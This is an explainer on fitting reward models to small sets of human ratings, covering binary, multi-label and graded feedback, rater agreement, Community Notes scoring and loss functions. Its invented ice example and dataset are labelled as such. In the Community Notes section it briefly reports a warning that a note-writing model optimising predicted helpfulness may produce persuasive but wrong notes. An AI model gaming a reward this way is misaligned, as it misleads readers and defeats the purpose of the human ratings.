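# Training a reward model from few human helpfulness ratings: yes-or-no, multi-label and combined feedback

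## What a reward model does and what it means for ratings to be sparse

A reward model is a program that predicts how people would judge a piece of text. It takes in the text, usually with the question or instruction that prompted it, and returns a number that is high if people would probably approve and low if they probably would not. Developers use that number to train the generator, the language model that produces the texts. The whole technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, interest in such methods led to the first widely used general-purpose language assistants.

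The best-known projects had tens of thousands of human judgements, or many more. A team starting on a new task may have a few hundred, or a few thousand if it is lucky. How much a reward model can learn from so few judgements depends a good deal on what the team asked its raters.

### The loop

The generator produces a batch of texts, and people read some of them and record their judgements. A developer then fits the reward model to those judgements, which means adjusting it until its scores for the rated texts come close to what the raters recorded. The reward model can then score texts that no one has read. The developer uses these scores either to pick the best of several candidate texts or to adjust the generator so that it produces high-scoring kinds of text more often. After that, the developer can collect ratings of the new texts and repeat the process.

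Most reward models are language models with a different final layer. An ordinary language model's final layer predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers replace it with a small layer, called a head, that outputs a score. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used this method to build the reward models for Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They started from versions of the chat model they meant to steer, so that the reward model would begin with the chat model's knowledge.

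*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is the historical pattern for this work. The researchers credit two earlier projects that had already trained summarisers on human judgements, but their version is large and well documented. Their generator summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the current generator, the initial generator and the post's author, and paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries.

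To make the reward model, they copied the summariser, added a head with random starting values, and trained it so that the gap between two summaries' scores predicted the odds of a labeller choosing one over the other. Finally, they trained the generator with reinforcement learning. The generator produced a summary, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the generator to favour summaries that scored well, with a penalty for straying too far from the original summariser.

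Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, because models trained this way produced longer summaries, but when Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference over the human-written summaries fell by only about 5%.

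Stiennon and colleagues took their larger reward model, which they had trained only on Reddit summaries, and tested it on summaries of news articles. Its scores matched the labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while the labellers matched one another 66.9% of the time. So a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can carry over to an unfamiliar kind of text and agree with labellers almost as often as they agree with one another. This result doesn't show whether a model trained on 800 ratings could do something similar.

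### Why a predictor is needed

The main reason to build a predictor, rather than have people judge the generator's texts as they come, is the number of texts. In the summary project, people made 64,832 comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Their reinforcement learning then ran for a million episodes, each producing one new summary that needed a score, or about fifteen summaries for every human comparison. At a minute each, judging a million summaries would take one person more than 16,000 hours.

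The labellers also could not have rated the summaries in advance, because the summaries did not yet exist. The smaller model changed after each batch of 512 summaries, so if people had replaced the reward model, training would have stopped nearly two thousand times to wait for their ratings.

Small projects also have far fewer human ratings than texts to score. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had 1,920 human-rated texts, but each training run required scores for roughly 22,000 new ones (908 stories, eight texts per story, three passes).

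A developer could do without a predictor by training the generator to imitate the texts that people approved. *Bridging the Gap* lists several dialogue and translation projects that did this. But imitation alone makes no use of the texts that people rejected, and it gives the developer no way to score new texts.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, a critical review of the method, explain why it can help to train a reward model first. Judging text is generally easier to learn than writing it, so a predictor's errors should shrink faster than a generator's as the number of labelled texts grows. They describe this as the premise of the approach. It seems plausible, but it doesn't establish how good a predictor fitted to a few hundred labels will be. There is a separate reason for the extra step when raters only say that one text is better than another. Their answers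 contain no score for a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise, so something has to turn the comparisons into numbers first.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" does two jobs in this literature, and it is easy to confuse them.

Sparse ratings are human ratings that cover only a small number of texts. Chaudhari and colleagues make the idea exact with two ratios:

- context coverage, κ = (prompts with human feedback) / (all possible prompts)
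- output coverage, ρ = (outputs with human feedback) / (all possible outputs for those prompts)

Both ratios are tiny in any real project. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can in principle produce about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token strings. Whether a project has a thousand ratings or a million, they cover a negligible fraction of those strings.

The ratings therefore do not determine the reward model, because many scoring rules fit the rated texts perfectly but score other texts differently. Suppose that every accurate text in the rated set was also long. A rule that rewards accuracy and a rule that rewards length would then fit equally well, and the problem would appear only when the generator produced a long, inaccurate text. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that almost all of the rules that fit will misrepresent what people want.

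That conclusion is a little too pessimistic. Nearly all of those 10⁴⁵ strings are gibberish that no generator would produce, and a reward model built on a trained language model does not learn a random one of the rules that fit the ratings. If it did, the transfer from Reddit posts to news articles would be hard to explain. In practice, the reward model's reliability depends mainly on how closely the rated texts resemble the ones it will later score. But the danger the argument describes is real, and it grows as the ratings get fewer.

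A sparse reward, as distinct from sparse ratings, is a single score for a whole text, given at the end. In the summary project, each token counted as a separate step for the learning algorithm, but the reward model scored only the completed summary. The algorithm therefore had to work out which of up to 48 tokens were responsible for the score. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this makes learning harder and increases the number of samples needed. They add that the problem is inherent to text, because people seldom give feedback on half a sentence.

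Neither kind of sparseness implies the other. Touvron and colleagues had more than a million comparisons, but their reward models gave only one score per response. A team with only 300 rated texts could still ask its raters to mark every sentence. More rated texts help with the first problem, and finer marking helps with the second. What follows is about the first problem, having too few rated texts.

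Published datasets differ widely in size. For Llama 2, in 2023, Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses 10,681 pairs of responses, and Stahl and colleagues used the 1,920 rated texts already mentioned. Small datasets are not new. One of the two forerunners that Stiennon and colleagues credit used a reward learned from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. These counts are not exactly comparable, because a comparison covers two texts and yields one judgement, while a rated text may have several scores. But the largest of these datasets is several hundred times the size of the smallest, which is too large a gap to be explained by the difference in units.

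### Five ways to rate one text

*Bridging the Gap* treats feedback as a function: a prompt and one or more outputs go in, and a judgement of some kind comes out. The formats differ in what kind of judgement that is. One short text is enough to show them. Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float?" and the generator produces this invented answer, text A:

> Ice floats because water shrinks as it freezes, which makes the ice lighter than the water around it.

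The answer reads well and is wrong, since water expands as it freezes. One of the formats needs a second text for comparison. Text B, also invented, gives the correct account:

> Ice floats because water expands as it freezes, so a litre of ice weighs less than a litre of water.

| Format | What the rater answers | Record for text A |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | Is this explanation helpful? | No |
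| Multi-label feedback | Which of these apply: clear, accurate, biased? | Clear: yes. Accurate: no. Biased: no |
| Attribute ratings | How correct and how clear is it, from 0 to 4? | Correctness 1, clarity 4 |
| Pairwise preference | Which is better, A or B? | B |
| Combined feedback | Is it helpful, and which labels apply? | Helpful: no. Clear: yes. Accurate: no. Biased: no |

Binary feedback is one yes-or-no verdict per text, recorded in a dataset as a 0 or a 1. It is the simplest format the survey describes.

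Multi-label feedback is a set of yes-or-no labels, any number of which may apply to the same text. A text can be both clear and biased, for example, or have none of the listed qualities. Depending on the label, a "yes" can be praise, as with "accurate", or criticism, as with "biased".

An attribute rating grades one quality on a scale, while a label records only whether the quality is present. The table uses the scale from 0 to 4 that Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer2. Under their guidelines, a correctness score of 1 means that the text has some correct elements but is mostly wrong or incomplete. Text A fits that description because its claim that ice is lighter than the same volume of water is correct, but its explanation is backwards.

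A pairwise preference is a judgement of which of two texts is better, not of whether either is good. Some projects also record how strong the preference is. Touvron and colleagues had annotators grade each choice on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

Combined feedback joins an overall verdict to separate labels or attribute ratings for the same text. For *HelpSteer*, an earlier dataset of 37,000 samples, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They objected that the open preference datasets of the time did not specify what made one response more helpful than another. In the table, the combined record for text A helps narrow down why the rater rejected it, whereas a developer who sees only the binary "no" cannot tell whether the rater objected to the physics or the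 prose.

People also give feedback by commenting on texts or correcting them by hand, but this is a different kind of data and requires different methods.

Whichever format the raters use, the reward model usually scores a single text on its own. Touvron and colleagues note that even a model fitted only to comparisons does this. A model fitted to several labels or attributes can return several scores, and someone then has to decide how to combine them into one.

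### A constructed example

The examples from here on use the following small dataset. Its ratings are invented, with figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

A generator has produced 1,000 short explanations like the one about why ice floats. Raters found 600 of them helpful and 400 not helpful. They also answered three yes-or-no questions about each text, marking 80% as accurate, 75% as clear and 3% as biased. The developer sets aside 200 texts for testing and trains the reward model on the other 800. If the split keeps the same proportions, the counts are as follows.

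| Texts marked | All 1,000 | Training (800) | Test (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| Accurate | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| Clear | 750 | 600 | 150 |
| Biased | 30 | 24 | 6 |

Every text has both a verdict and three labels, so this is combined feedback. A developer can ignore the labels to get a binary dataset, or ignore the verdicts to get a multi-label dataset. Both datasets contain the same texts, so the developer can test what each format adds without changing anything else.

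A dataset of 800 texts can have enough examples for one label and very few positive examples for another. The training set has 480 helpful texts and 320 unhelpful ones, which is a reasonable number of each. It has only 24 positive examples of bias, and the test set has six.

The totals don't establish that "helpful" just means "accurate and clear", even though 80% times 75% is 60%, exactly the share of helpful texts. Anywhere from 550 to 750 texts could be both accurate and clear, and even if the number were exactly 600, those need not be the 600 texts that the raters called helpful. Only the records for individual texts can show how the verdict and the labels go together.

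## Choosing what to ask the raters

Rater time is usually the scarcest resource in a small project. A developer with fifty hours of it can collect one quick verdict on each of many texts, ask several questions about fewer texts, or have several people read the same text. It is best to choose before rating starts, because later analysis can't recover answers to questions the raters weren't asked.

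### Information and time

Information theory sets an upper limit on what an answer can teach. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share p of the answers is "yes", each answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

In the constructed dataset, raters found 60% of the texts helpful, so each helpfulness verdict carries 0.97 bits of information. The label "accurate" carries 0.72 bits and "clear" carries 0.81. "Biased" carries only 0.19, because raters judged about 97% of the texts not biased.

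K yes-or-no labels can carry at most K bits, and they usually carry much less. The three labels here carry 1.73 bits in total if they are independent, and less if they are not. For example, if 700 of the 1,000 texts were both accurate and clear, 100 only accurate, 50 only clear and 150 neither, an accurate text would be much more likely to be clear than an inaccurate one. Those two labels would then carry 1.32 bits together instead of 1.53. An overall verdict adds little information if raters more or less work it out from the labels.

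Extra questions take time, but the rater reads the text only once. If a verdict takes 5 seconds and each label takes 10, fifty hours of rater time would yield the following.

| Reading time per text | Verdict only | Verdict and three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2,769 texts, about 2,700 bits | 1,894 texts, at most 5,100 bits |
| 10 seconds | 12,000 texts, about 11,700 bits | 4,000 texts, at most 10,800 bits |

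Labels add little to the rating time for long texts, because raters spend most of it reading. For one-line texts, the time spent on labels shrinks the dataset by two thirds, so collecting them may yield less information than collecting verdicts alone. These timings are invented, but a team can measure its own in an hour of trial rating.

One problem with counting bits is that noise counts too. A rater who answers by flipping a coin produces a full bit per text but gives no information about the texts. So a developer also needs to know whether two raters give the same answer for the same text.

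### Measuring agreement

The plain percentage of matching answers is misleading, because two raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each said "yes" at their usual rate but ignored the text. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

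Suppose that two raters judge the same 100 texts for helpfulness and for bias.

| | Both yes | Only rater 1 yes | Only rater 2 yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Biased | 1 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 96% | 0.31 |

For "helpful", each rater says "yes" 60% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58. For "biased", chance agreement is 94%. The raters match on 96% of the texts, but they both flagged only one of the five texts that either of them flagged. A reward model would learn very little about bias from either rater's labels.

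Finer labels generally produce less agreement. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled user messages from two public collections of chatbot logs by whether they contained feedback on the chatbot's previous reply, such as praise, a correction or a rephrased request. Two of the researchers independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 when they only separated feedback from no feedback, and 0.60 when they used six classes, four of them kinds of negative feedback.

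A middle version with three classes (positive feedback, negative feedback and none) had an agreement of 0.74, slightly above the two-class version. With so few conversations, that difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every added distinction lowers agreement. Telling praise from complaint is easier than telling whether a complaint includes a correction. These figures concern users' messages, not the helpfulness of texts, so a team rating explanations should expect different numbers and measure its own agreement.

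The same study allowed one label per message, which did little harm because only 5 of 443 messages fitted more than one. But for explanations, limiting raters to a single label would lose much of what they noticed, since at least 550 texts in the constructed dataset are both accurate and clear.

### When a five-point scale helps

A developer can offer more answer options for one question instead of adding questions. An answer on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, cite earlier experiments in which finer scales did better than binary ones. In one of these, a three-point scale needed fewer questions to reach the same performance. Their own experiment shows that much depends on how the ratings are aggregated.

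They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each answered on an eleven-point scale. They then used the answers of up to 20 of them to predict how the other 19's answers would be distributed over the scale. One method, averaging, took the shares of raters who chose each score and moved them towards the usual shares across all questions. The other, a small neural network, learned from past questions how each rater's answers related to those of the wider group.

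On the five-point version of the data, the network needed about ten raters to predict as well as averaging did with eighteen, or 44% fewer. On the eleven-point version, it needed 54% fewer. On the yes-or-no version, it needed seventeen raters, only one fewer than averaging.

Averaging estimates the share of people at or below a given score by counting how many raters fell on each side of it, ignoring how far away they were. If one rater is always harsh, a −1 from her is nearly praise and a −5 is routine, and a method that uses her past ratings can take that difference into account. A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how far she was from the cutoff, so the method can't use that information.

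The experiment compared two ways of combining ratings on the same scale, so it doesn't show that ten five-point raters are equivalent to eighteen yes-or-no raters. The researchers also didn't ask anyone a yes-or-no question. They converted eleven-point answers to "yes" or "no" and assigned neutral ones at random, which adds some noise.

Training the network also takes ratings. Kagrecha and colleagues work through a project with 10,000 items and 20 ratings each, or 200,000 in all. They use a saving of 29%, which they found when they scored predictions in a way closer to how reward models learn. The network would then need 14 ratings per item, plus 20 more on each of 1,000 training items, for a total of 160,000. On the same assumptions, a project with fewer than about 3,300 items would need more ratings with the network than with averaging. With 1,000 items, it would need 34,000 instead of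 20,000. For a small team, then, a five-point scale is worth offering if the training method will use the points, but it wastes the raters' effort if the answers will be converted to yes or no.

### "Slightly better" as a share of the population

That conversion is common. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team had annotators grade their preferences on four levels, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. The paper proposes keeping every level and treating each as the share of the population that would prefer the first text. "Better" means everyone would, "slightly better" means 75% would, and "same" means half would.

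The reward model then learns from these shares directly. If r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the two texts and Z is the share the rater reported, training minimises

−Z log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) log σ(r₂ − r₁),

where σ turns a gap between scores into a probability. With Z equal to 0 or 1, this is the usual method for plain preferences. With Z at 0.75, the model learns to make the gap moderate, not as wide as possible.

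The theory assumes only that the raters' reports are right on average. Suppose that 80% of people would prefer text B to text A. A rater with two options should then choose B with probability 0.8. A rater who may also answer "same" could choose B with probability 0.6 and "same" with probability 0.4. If "same" counts as 0.5, the average is still 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06. With five options, the rater could mostly answer that B is "slightly better", and the variance would fall to 0.01.

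Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their assumption, finer feedback never increases the Rademacher complexity. This measures how easily a model can fit random noise in its training data, and so how much worse it may perform on new data. The theorem does not establish the size of any reduction.

To find the size, they trained two small language models as reward models on about 80,000 pairs of responses and tested both on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons from outside the training data.

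| Labels in training | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from letting raters answer "same". The differences were much smaller on pairs held out from the training dataset, at most about half a percentage point. In a separate test with a fixed number of pairs, training on a mix of ties and clear preferences did not consistently lower RewardBench scores and sometimes raised them slightly, but a model trained only on ties learned nothing useful.

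These labels came from a much larger reward model, not from people. The researchers treated its scores as the true population shares and drew labels from them at random, as the theory requires. The experiment therefore shows that finer labels help if they are right on average. It did not test whether people can look at two texts and report what share of the population would prefer one of them, and people who overestimate how many others share their taste would break the assumption. Still, the suggested instruction is easy to try. Telling raters that "slightly better" means that three people in four would choose this text gives them a more precise standard than the words alone.

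### More texts or more raters

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 yes-or-no ratings. It can have one person rate each of 1,000 texts, or three people rate each of 333. Assume each rater is right 80% of the time and raters make mistakes independently.

With one rater per text, the team gets 1,000 labels, about 200 of them wrong. With three raters per text and a majority vote, it gets 333 labels, of which 89.6% are right and about 35 are wrong. The smaller dataset is cleaner but holds less information. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a single 80% reliable rating gives 0.28 bits about the right answer, or 278 bits over 1,000 texts. Three such ratings of one text give only 0.59 bits, even if the team keeps the individual votes, because the second and third ratings partly repeat the first. That comes to 198 bits over 333 texts.

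For training data, one rater per text is a sensible default. The reward model then trains on three times as many texts as it would with three raters per text, which reduces the main danger of sparse ratings, too narrow a range of texts. Using several raters per text makes more sense when texts are scarce, for instance if the generator is slow or the task has only 300 prompts. Test texts also need several raters, because a wrong label there makes a good prediction look like an error. A reasonable split of the 1,000 ratings is 700 training texts with one rater each and 100 test texts with three each, which also allows agreement between raters to be measured with kappa.

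A majority vote relies on raters making mistakes independently, which they may not do. Text A in the ice example contains a mistake that many readers would miss. If all three raters believe that water shrinks as it freezes, they will agree that the text is accurate, and the vote won't correct their shared error. Voting also doesn't help when raters divide along lines that have little to do with the quality of the text, a problem that one large public system deals with.

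### How Community Notes combines ratings from people who disagree

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme of the social network X. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and may tick reasons for their rating. X shows a note to everyone only if it earns helpful status. When the programme began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a condition that a well-organised group could meet by itself.

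Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. Ratings go into a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. In the coding that *Community Notes by X* sets out, "not helpful" is 0, "somewhat helpful" 0.5 and "helpful" 1. Most cells are empty, because each person rates only a few notes. The algorithm then looks for numbers that reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible through the formula

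predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The product fᵤ · fₙ represents the effect of viewpoint. It is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without anyone declaring them. The note's score is iₙ, its own helpfulness after accounting for leniency and viewpoint.

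Two invented notes, each with eight "helpful" ratings and two "not helpful", show the effect. In both examples, μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Average rating | Note's viewpoint fₙ | Note's score iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 8 of 8 helpful | 0 of 2 helpful | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note Q | 4 of 5 helpful | 4 of 5 helpful | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

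An average cannot tell the notes apart. The formula attributes all of note P's success to its having found a friendly audience, and gives note Q credit for pleasing both sides. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, which would pull these numbers towards zero.)

The standard method treats all raters as equally good judges once it has allowed for leniency and viewpoint. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) adds one number per rater, which multiplies the note's score and measures how closely that person's ratings follow it. Raters who follow it closely count for more. On 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes, this version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard method's accuracy on heavily rated notes. There is no independent record of which notes are good, so such comparisons have to rely on the ratings.

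All these methods need some texts that more than one person has rated. If one person rates the first 500 texts in a project and another rates the rest, and the second says "no" more often, you can't tell from the data whether she is stricter or her texts are worse. Having both rate the same 100 texts would largely settle the question. With three raters, such a shared set is enough to estimate how lenient each one is, but it is unlikely to be enough to estimate their viewpoints.

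Even Community Notes runs short of ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs ten ratings to reach helpful status, and that 54% of the notes awaiting a decision have fewer. Asking raters for more than a rating may make the shortage worse. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied "collaborative" notes, which a language model drafts and revises in response to written suggestions. These had a median of 5 raters, against 12 for other AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. The researchers suspect that people avoid rating collaborative notes because they feel expected to write suggestions and because they dislike working with an AI, but they tested neither explanation.

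Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose also using the ratings to train language models that write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a new note. The formula above would then convert these simulated ratings into an expected iₙ, which would be the reward for the language model that wrote the note. Predicting the ratings first, instead of the final score, preserves information about how raters disagree.

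Li and colleagues warn that a model that maximises predicted helpfulness may learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or bland ones that offend nobody. They suggest rewarding novelty as well, and leaving the decision to publish with human raters.

Parts of this now exist. Miller and colleagues describe a system simpler than a simulated panel of diverse raters, with a note writer trained using what people had previously found helpful and a filter that predicts whether a draft will reach helpful status. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. These figures come from the operators' own evaluation, and part of the saving comes from a model that deletes weak notes after as few as three ratings. They still suggest that predicted ratings can reduce the need for human ones, at least where millions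 of past ratings are available to learn from.

### Writing definitions and handling unticked boxes

Raters can only agree on a label if they understand it the same way. De and colleagues sorted the written suggestions on collaborative notes using a procedure that a small team could copy. Two of them independently labelled 100 suggestions, drafted categories, discussed their disagreements, labelled the sample again and revised the definitions. The team then measured agreement between human annotators on 100 other suggestions. Kappa was 0.88 for intent (seven categories), 0.98 for amount of evidence and 0.95 for specificity.

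Fine-grained labels can evidently produce high agreement if someone has worked on the definitions. Hired raters who see only the finished definitions will probably agree less than people who have argued over a hundred examples, so it is better to test the definitions on the raters who will use them.

A good definition settles unclear cases in advance. Text A is partly right, so a rater may not know how to answer "Is it accurate?", but "Answer no if any statement that the explanation depends on is false" gives a clear result. The definition of "biased" should state whether a plain factual error counts, or raters will use the label for anything they dislike.

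The form matters as much as the wording. Many forms let raters tick whichever labels apply, then record a 1 for each ticked box and a 0 for each empty one. The 1 is fairly trustworthy, but the 0 may mean either that the rater considered the label and rejected it or that she never read that far.

Community Notes data have this problem because raters don't have to give reasons, and datasets built on them, such as COMMUNITYNOTES, have it too. One public record, Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), shows a rating of "helpful" with a 1 for "clear" and a 0 for "informative". The 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the rater found the note uninformative. The record also has a 0 in a separate field named "helpful", which can hardly be a judgement of the note because the rater's verdict was "helpful".

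Missed ticks do the most damage to rare labels. Suppose the constructed dataset had used optional boxes, and raters had ticked "biased" for only half of the texts they would have called biased if asked. The reward model would then train on 24 texts correctly labelled "biased" and another 24 biased texts wrongly labelled "not biased".

The remedy is to require an answer to each question, with "not sure" as an option, and to store blanks separately from "no". This adds a few seconds per label. If the ratings already exist, the team can sample 100 texts where the box was left empty, ask raters the question directly, and count how many say "yes". A label as rare as "biased" would need a larger sample, or one drawn from texts that seem likely to qualify.

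## Fitting the reward model to a small set of ratings

When the raters have finished, the developer has a table in which each row contains one text, its prompt and the rater's answers. Fitting a simple reward model to 800 such rows can take less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The hard part is getting the model to predict ratings of new texts instead of just memorising the old ones.

### From a text to a score

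The developer first joins the prompt and the text into one input, because an answer is only helpful in relation to a question. A simple template puts the word "Question" before the prompt and "Answer" before the text. Texts scored later need the same template, since a different layout can change the scores.

A pretrained language model reads the input and converts it into a list of numbers called a representation. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the list has 2,048 numbers. The head then computes

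s = w · h + b

where h is the representation, w is a list of 2,048 weights, b is a constant and s is the score. To predict several labels, the developer attaches several heads to the same representation, each with its own w and b. Linear heads like these are common, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes.

Language models that write text process it from left to right, so only the representation at the last token can reflect the whole input. Developers therefore usually attach the head there. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this choice with heads that judged whether answers to science questions met particular criteria. A head on the last token reached a macro-F1 of 0.834, and a head on the average of all tokens reached only 0.761. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives "yes" and "no" answers equal importance,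 however rare one of them is.)

A more complex head makes little difference. When Xie and colleagues replaced the linear head with a small neural network, macro-F1 was 0.834 or 0.840, depending on the network's size. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports a similar result for a related task, estimating expected reward from a language model's internal states. The linear head's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.83, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 for seven neural networks.

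### Splitting the ratings by prompt

The developer needs some ratings for fitting the reward model, some for choosing settings and some for a final test. Assigning texts to these groups at random causes problems when several texts answer the same prompt.

Suppose the 1,000 explanations in the constructed dataset answer 250 questions, four per question. If the developer picks 200 test explanations at random, about 99% of them will answer a question that also appears in the training set. Some will be nearly identical to a training explanation, because a generator often gives much the same answer twice. A model could then do well on the test by memorizing, for example, that raters liked the explanations of why ice floats.

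Splitting by prompt solves this problem by putting all four texts about ice in the same group. Xie and colleagues did this with their science questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits linear heads to a different kind of label and also splits by question, on the grounds that representations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

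In the constructed dataset, 50 questions (200 texts) would go to the test set. Of the other 200 questions, the developer could use 160 (640 texts) for fitting and 40 as a development set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. To use more of the data for fitting, the developer could instead divide the 200 questions into five groups and fit the model five times, each time with a different group as the development set. The developer then refits on all 800 texts with the settings that did best on average.

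### Four losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the ratings, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Which loss to use depends on what the raters recorded. The examples for the four losses below use the ice texts from earlier, with invented scores and natural logarithms.

For one yes-or-no verdict, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy. The model first turns the score into a probability, p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). If y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the loss is

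−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Suppose the model gives text A, the wrong explanation, a score of 0.85. The predicted probability of "helpful" is then 0.70. The rater said "no", so the loss is −log 0.30 = 1.20. If the rater had said "yes", the loss would have been 0.36. The loss is much larger for confident mistakes. With a predicted probability of 0.99 for the same text and a rating of "no", it would have been 4.61. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses this loss to fit heads to responses labelled good or bad, with no pairs.

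With K labels, the developer adds up the K cross-entropies:

Σₖ [−yₖ log pₖ − (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

Raters marked text A as clear, not accurate and not biased. If the three heads predict 0.90 for "clear", 0.60 for "accurate" and 0.05 for "biased", the losses are 0.11, 0.92 and 0.05, which sum to 1.07 when added before rounding. Most of the total comes from the accuracy error. If a rater left a question blank, the developer can leave its loss out of the sum.

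When the developer adds the losses together, the labels can influence one another only through shared layers that the developer also trains. If the developer trains only the heads, the result is the same as fitting each head separately.

Squared error is the simplest loss for attribute ratings. Suppose text A has a correctness rating of 1 and a clarity rating of 4. If the model predicts 2.5 and 3.5, the squared errors are (2.5 − 1)² = 2.25 and (3.5 − 4)² = 0.25, so an error three times as large counts nine times as much. Squared error also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which the raters may not have intended.

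For pairs, most projects use the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 method for ranking competitors. It is the loss for graded preferences from the previous section, with the rater's reported share set to 1. If the rater chose text B over text A, the loss is

−log σ(r_B − r_A)

With scores of 1.85 for B and 0.85 for A, the predicted probability that B wins is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen A, the loss would have been 1.31.

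The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two texts' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 0.85 therefore has no meaning on its own, and two texts whose scores differ by 1 may both be excellent or both be useless. For this reason, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports differences in reward for each configuration it tests.

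A chess player's rating is estimated separately from other players' ratings and becomes reliable after many games. Texts are rarely compared more than once, so N texts usually give only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate ratings takes at least on the order of N log N. The method still works because it uses one set of weights to compute every score from the text's representation, rather than estimating each score separately. With a linear head, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two texts' representations.

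### 240,000 pairs from 1,000 verdicts

Yes-or-no verdicts can be turned into pairs too. In the constructed dataset, each of the 600 helpful texts should score higher than each of the 400 unhelpful ones, which gives 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs.

The pairs follow entirely from the 1,000 verdicts, so they add no information to the roughly 970 bits in the verdicts. They also multiply mistakes, since a text that a rater wrongly marked as helpful is now preferred in 400 pairs.

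With so many pairs, a developer can misjudge how long to train, because a single pass over them uses each helpful text 400 times and each unhelpful text 600 times. Splitting the data before making pairs is also important. The 800 training texts then give 480 × 320 = 153,600 pairs, none of which includes a test text. If the developer made the pairs first, almost every text would end up in both the training and test sets.

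Nearly all of these pairs contain responses to different prompts. With four responses to each of 250 prompts, only about 720 pairs would share a prompt if the ratings were spread at random.

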